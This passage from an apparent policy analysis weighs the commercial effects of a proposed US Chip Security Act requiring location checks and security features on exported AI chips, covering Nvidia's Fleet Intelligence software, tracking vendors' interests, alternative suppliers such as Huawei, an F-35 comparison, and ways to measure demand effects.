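| Compliance staff, audits and incident response | Unknown | CSIS lists these tasks without a price |

Manufacturers that sell in Europe would have to pay for some of what the standard requires anyway, to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. An American standard that accepted the same evidence would add much less to their costs than one that made them repeat the tests.

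### Is it feasible?

Several participants in this debate have changed their position or said different things in different places. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association expressed doubts about feasibility that conflict with what Representative Foster says Nvidia, one of its members, told him privately. MIT Technology Review published his account on 12 November.

Nvidia did not confirm the account, and Foster, as a co-sponsor of the Act, has a reason to present it as practical. But he had been saying this since at least May 2025, when he told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

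Nvidia's public position shifted quickly in late 2026. In October, MIT Technology Review asked the company whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia replied that the diversion found so far was "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already had, which questioned whether tracking was worth the trouble but did not address whether it would work. By 30 November, when the company made the software compulsory for overseas neoclouds, an Nvidia press release was presenting it as a way to combat smuggling. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Bloomberg called the wider overhaul a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

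Nvidia announced this the day before three days of congressional hearings began, so politics may explain the timing. The announcement is still better evidence than Foster's recollection, because Nvidia has publicly committed to deploying the software. Huang told senators in written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

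The industry association's concern about scale is still reasonable. Fleet Intelligence probably covers fewer GPUs than Megaspeed alone reportedly bought, and until now installing it has been voluntary. Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before a mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaign arm of CAIS, calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. CSET makes a sensible proposal to have BIS let each company choose its own method at first, watch how the methods perform, and decide after a testing period whether to mandate any of them.

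### Companies that sell tracking

On 18 June 2026, six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Act. They predicted that it would lead to "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 in March, so the letter went to legislators who were already fairly sympathetic.

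The signatories have a commercial interest. One of them, GeoComply, confirms customers' locations for businesses such as Amazon Prime Video and the betting company FanDuel. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that location verification "would likely be the primary monitoring technique" under the Act. Such a mandate would create a large new market for GeoComply's services.

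The Semiconductor Industry Association predicts the opposite. It told Congress that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips. Its members would gain from fewer restrictions and the tracking companies would gain from more, so neither prediction is very reliable without evidence about what buyers do.

### Where would buyers go?

If a location check drove away even a few large customers, the lost sales could easily cost more than the standard itself. At its latest quarterly rate, 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue is about $4.6 billion a year, roughly 370 times the highest cost estimate for the landmark network.

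But a customer who leaves has to find another supplier. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. All three companies are American, so the Act would apply to all their exports. A buyer could avoid owning a tracked chip by renting from Google or Amazon, but then an American company would have complete control of the machine.

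CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit, because their products may look politically neutral. That seems unlikely soon, since no company in those countries sells data-centre AI chips in volumes close to Nvidia's. Israel's best-known maker of such chips, Habana Labs, has belonged to Intel since 2019. American export controls can also apply to chips made abroad with American tools, so a French design would not automatically fall outside the Act.

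Huawei is the more serious alternative, but it is short of chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, against an estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for Nvidia's H20 alone. These are older figures from a campaign group, and Huawei has probably increased production since. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This suggests that Huawei has few chips to spare for foreign customers, though the comparison covers only two sites and not China's whole supply.

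Huawei can still make small deals. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips by 2026, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. That month BIS warned that using Huawei's most advanced chips could violate US export rules, which gives foreign companies another reason to hesitate.

A cancelled order may not reduce Nvidia's revenue at the moment. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, says demand still exceeds supply. The Institute for Progress has argued that when chips are scarce, selling more to China leaves fewer for everyone else. By the same reasoning, if a company in Jakarta refused a tracked chip, Nvidia could sell it to someone in Texas.

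This protection will end when supply catches up. Switching also has lasting effects, because engineers who rewrite their software for Huawei's chips have less reason to return. A standard written in 2027 might do little commercial damage that year and much more in 2032, when buyers may have better alternatives.

### What buyers have done so far

China's recent purchases are a poor guide to how other countries would react. According to Crawford, citing Reuters, Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports, which left the 600,000 in Hong Kong held up there. Those chips would be worth $21 billion at $35,000 each. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, so customers wanted them. The Chip Security Act was not law, and no American rule required those chips to report their location.

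Beijing's wish to build up its own chip industry was the obstacle to American chip sales in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that looser American sales policy does not appear to be changing that effort. A location requirement might give Chinese officials another excuse to block imports, as the H20 dispute suggests, but dropping it would not open the Chinese market.

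Beijing has also condemned the bills directly, with its embassy in Washington warning in July 2026 of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The embassy was responding to all three chip bills at once, and its objection doesn't show what a company in Singapore or Munich would buy.

Gulf buyers have accepted fairly intrusive terms. The chief executive of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, told the Financial Times in 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

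Europe still buys American chips, even as it talks more about independence from American technology. Mistral, a French company that offers a European alternative to American AI models, announced in June 2025 that its new cloud service would start with 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell systems.

These cases show that buyers will put up with a lot to get the best chips. None of them is a direct test, because no buyer could choose between a chip with a location check and an equally good one without it. They also don't show what buyers would accept from a supplier whose lead had shrunk.

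### The F-35 comparison

CSIS compares the Act to the F-35, an American fighter jet whose buyers depend on the United States for software and parts. CSIS says Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from or reconsidered purchases because of rising costs, a wish for strategic autonomy, and American control through embedded software.

The F-35 comparison is weaker than it first appears. Spain and Portugal had not ordered the jet, and Switzerland's dispute was mainly about the price. Denmark decided to buy 16 more in October 2025, during its dispute with Washington over Greenland. Countries that reject the F-35 can also choose from several good European fighters, while a cloud company has no equivalent to Nvidia to switch to.

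Unhappy chip buyers can also leave sooner than unhappy air forces. An air force keeps a fighter for 30 years or more and can't fly it for long without the manufacturer's help, while a data centre may replace its chips after five years. In that respect, chipmakers are more likely to lose customers than Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35.

F-35 buyers worry chiefly that Washington could disable their aircraft, which is closer to a kill switch than to a location check. The comparison with AI chips would be much stronger if Congress went further. Bot Mutiny reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which an advanced GPU would need a valid operating licence before it could connect. He told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A foreign buyer planning a five-year investment has to consider future laws as well as this one, so a clear statutory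 ban on remote disabling would have some commercial value.

### Could a standard increase sales?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which let smugglers divert more chips. If officials could verify that chips had stayed in their approved locations, they could approve more exports without accepting more diversion, which could raise sales.

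At least one seller finds this attractive. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller of Nvidia systems, set up a regional hub in Malaysia, where the November rule now requires licences. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that honest customers who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". If promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help them get approved, he said, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". He worried about delay and "vilifying an entire region", but did not object to the tracking itself.

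Faster approval could be worth a lot. If the Malaysian company with 10,000 H200s could rent each one out for $2 an hour, receiving them a month sooner would bring in about $14.6 million, more than the highest estimate for running the landmark network for a year. One reseller's opinion is weak evidence, though, and Rudometkin's answer depended on the tool helping. The Chip Security Act does not promise compliant buyers a faster licence. Unless BIS or Congress makes that promise, they would pay for the checks with no assurance of getting anything back.

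A standard might also raise sales by making the chips better. Customers had connected more than 100,000 GPUs to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence before Nvidia announced that some customers would have to do so. Martin notes that Nvidia offered it free, as a way for a company to see all its GPUs at once. Its early growth suggests that owners will accept remote checks that help them run their data centres, though it doesn't show that they would pay for the checks or welcome them if the results went mainly to BIS.

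### Who benefits from each requirement

A useful test of a feature is whether a company in Texas that needs no export licence would still want it. Such a company would want most of the sample baseline but not most of the location functions.

| Requirement | What the buyer gains | What the US government gains |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and rollback protection | Protection from intruders | More believable replies from the chip |
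| Memory isolation | Protection for models and customers' data | Very little |
| Flaw reporting and five years of fixes | A longer secure life for the chip | Fewer weaknesses for smugglers |
| Tamper response | Some protection from theft or a dishonest data centre | Harder key extraction |
| Timed location checks | Little, unless they speed up a licence | Evidence that a chip has not gone to China |
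| Register of owners and locations | Very little | Leads for investigators |
| Kill switch | A new way to lose the whole data centre | Control after the sale |

Selling the whole package, including the location check, as protection for the buyer would be misleading, and foreign customers would notice. It would be more honest to certify the security properties separately and let buyers' own laboratories confirm them. A German bank could then want the certificate for its own reasons and accept the location check as a condition of getting an American chip. If one certificate covered both, buyers who distrusted the location check could come to distrust the security properties too.

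### How to find out which effect is larger

Nvidia's new rule is a chance to measure this, because it applies to neoclouds outside the United States but not to every foreign buyer. An economist could compare the two groups:

effect of the requirement = change in neoclouds' orders − change in similar buyers' orders

Suppose neoclouds in Germany and Japan ordered 20 per cent more chips in 2027, while other cloud companies there ordered 30 per cent more. The requirement might then have reduced the neoclouds' growth by 10 percentage points. The comparison should exclude Malaysia and the other four countries in the November rule, because BIS imposed new licence requirements there in the same month. Even in Germany and Japan, neoclouds might grow more slowly for other reasons, such as trouble borrowing money, so the comparison is useful only if the two groups' orders followed similar trends before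 the requirement.

While chips are scarce, cancelled orders and lost bids would show how the standard affects demand better than total shipments would, especially if customers gave their reasons. If Nvidia sells everything it makes, another customer will buy the chips from a cancelled order, and total sales won't fall. Public tenders would also be informative if they excluded chips with a location function or started to require a recognised security certificate.

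BIS could test the opposite claim by publishing how long licences take for buyers who accept location checks and for similar buyers who don't. If compliant orders took 30 days and the others 120, that would be good evidence for the tracking companies' prediction of faster approvals. If both took 120 days, buyers would be paying for checks that didn't speed up their approvals.

Nvidia and its resellers hold most of the order data and have little reason to publish it. Commerce could collect it confidentially, because the June text already requires a yearly assessment of how foreign chips compete with American ones. Commerce should start collecting before the first rule takes effect, since nobody can reconstruct a reliable baseline afterwards.
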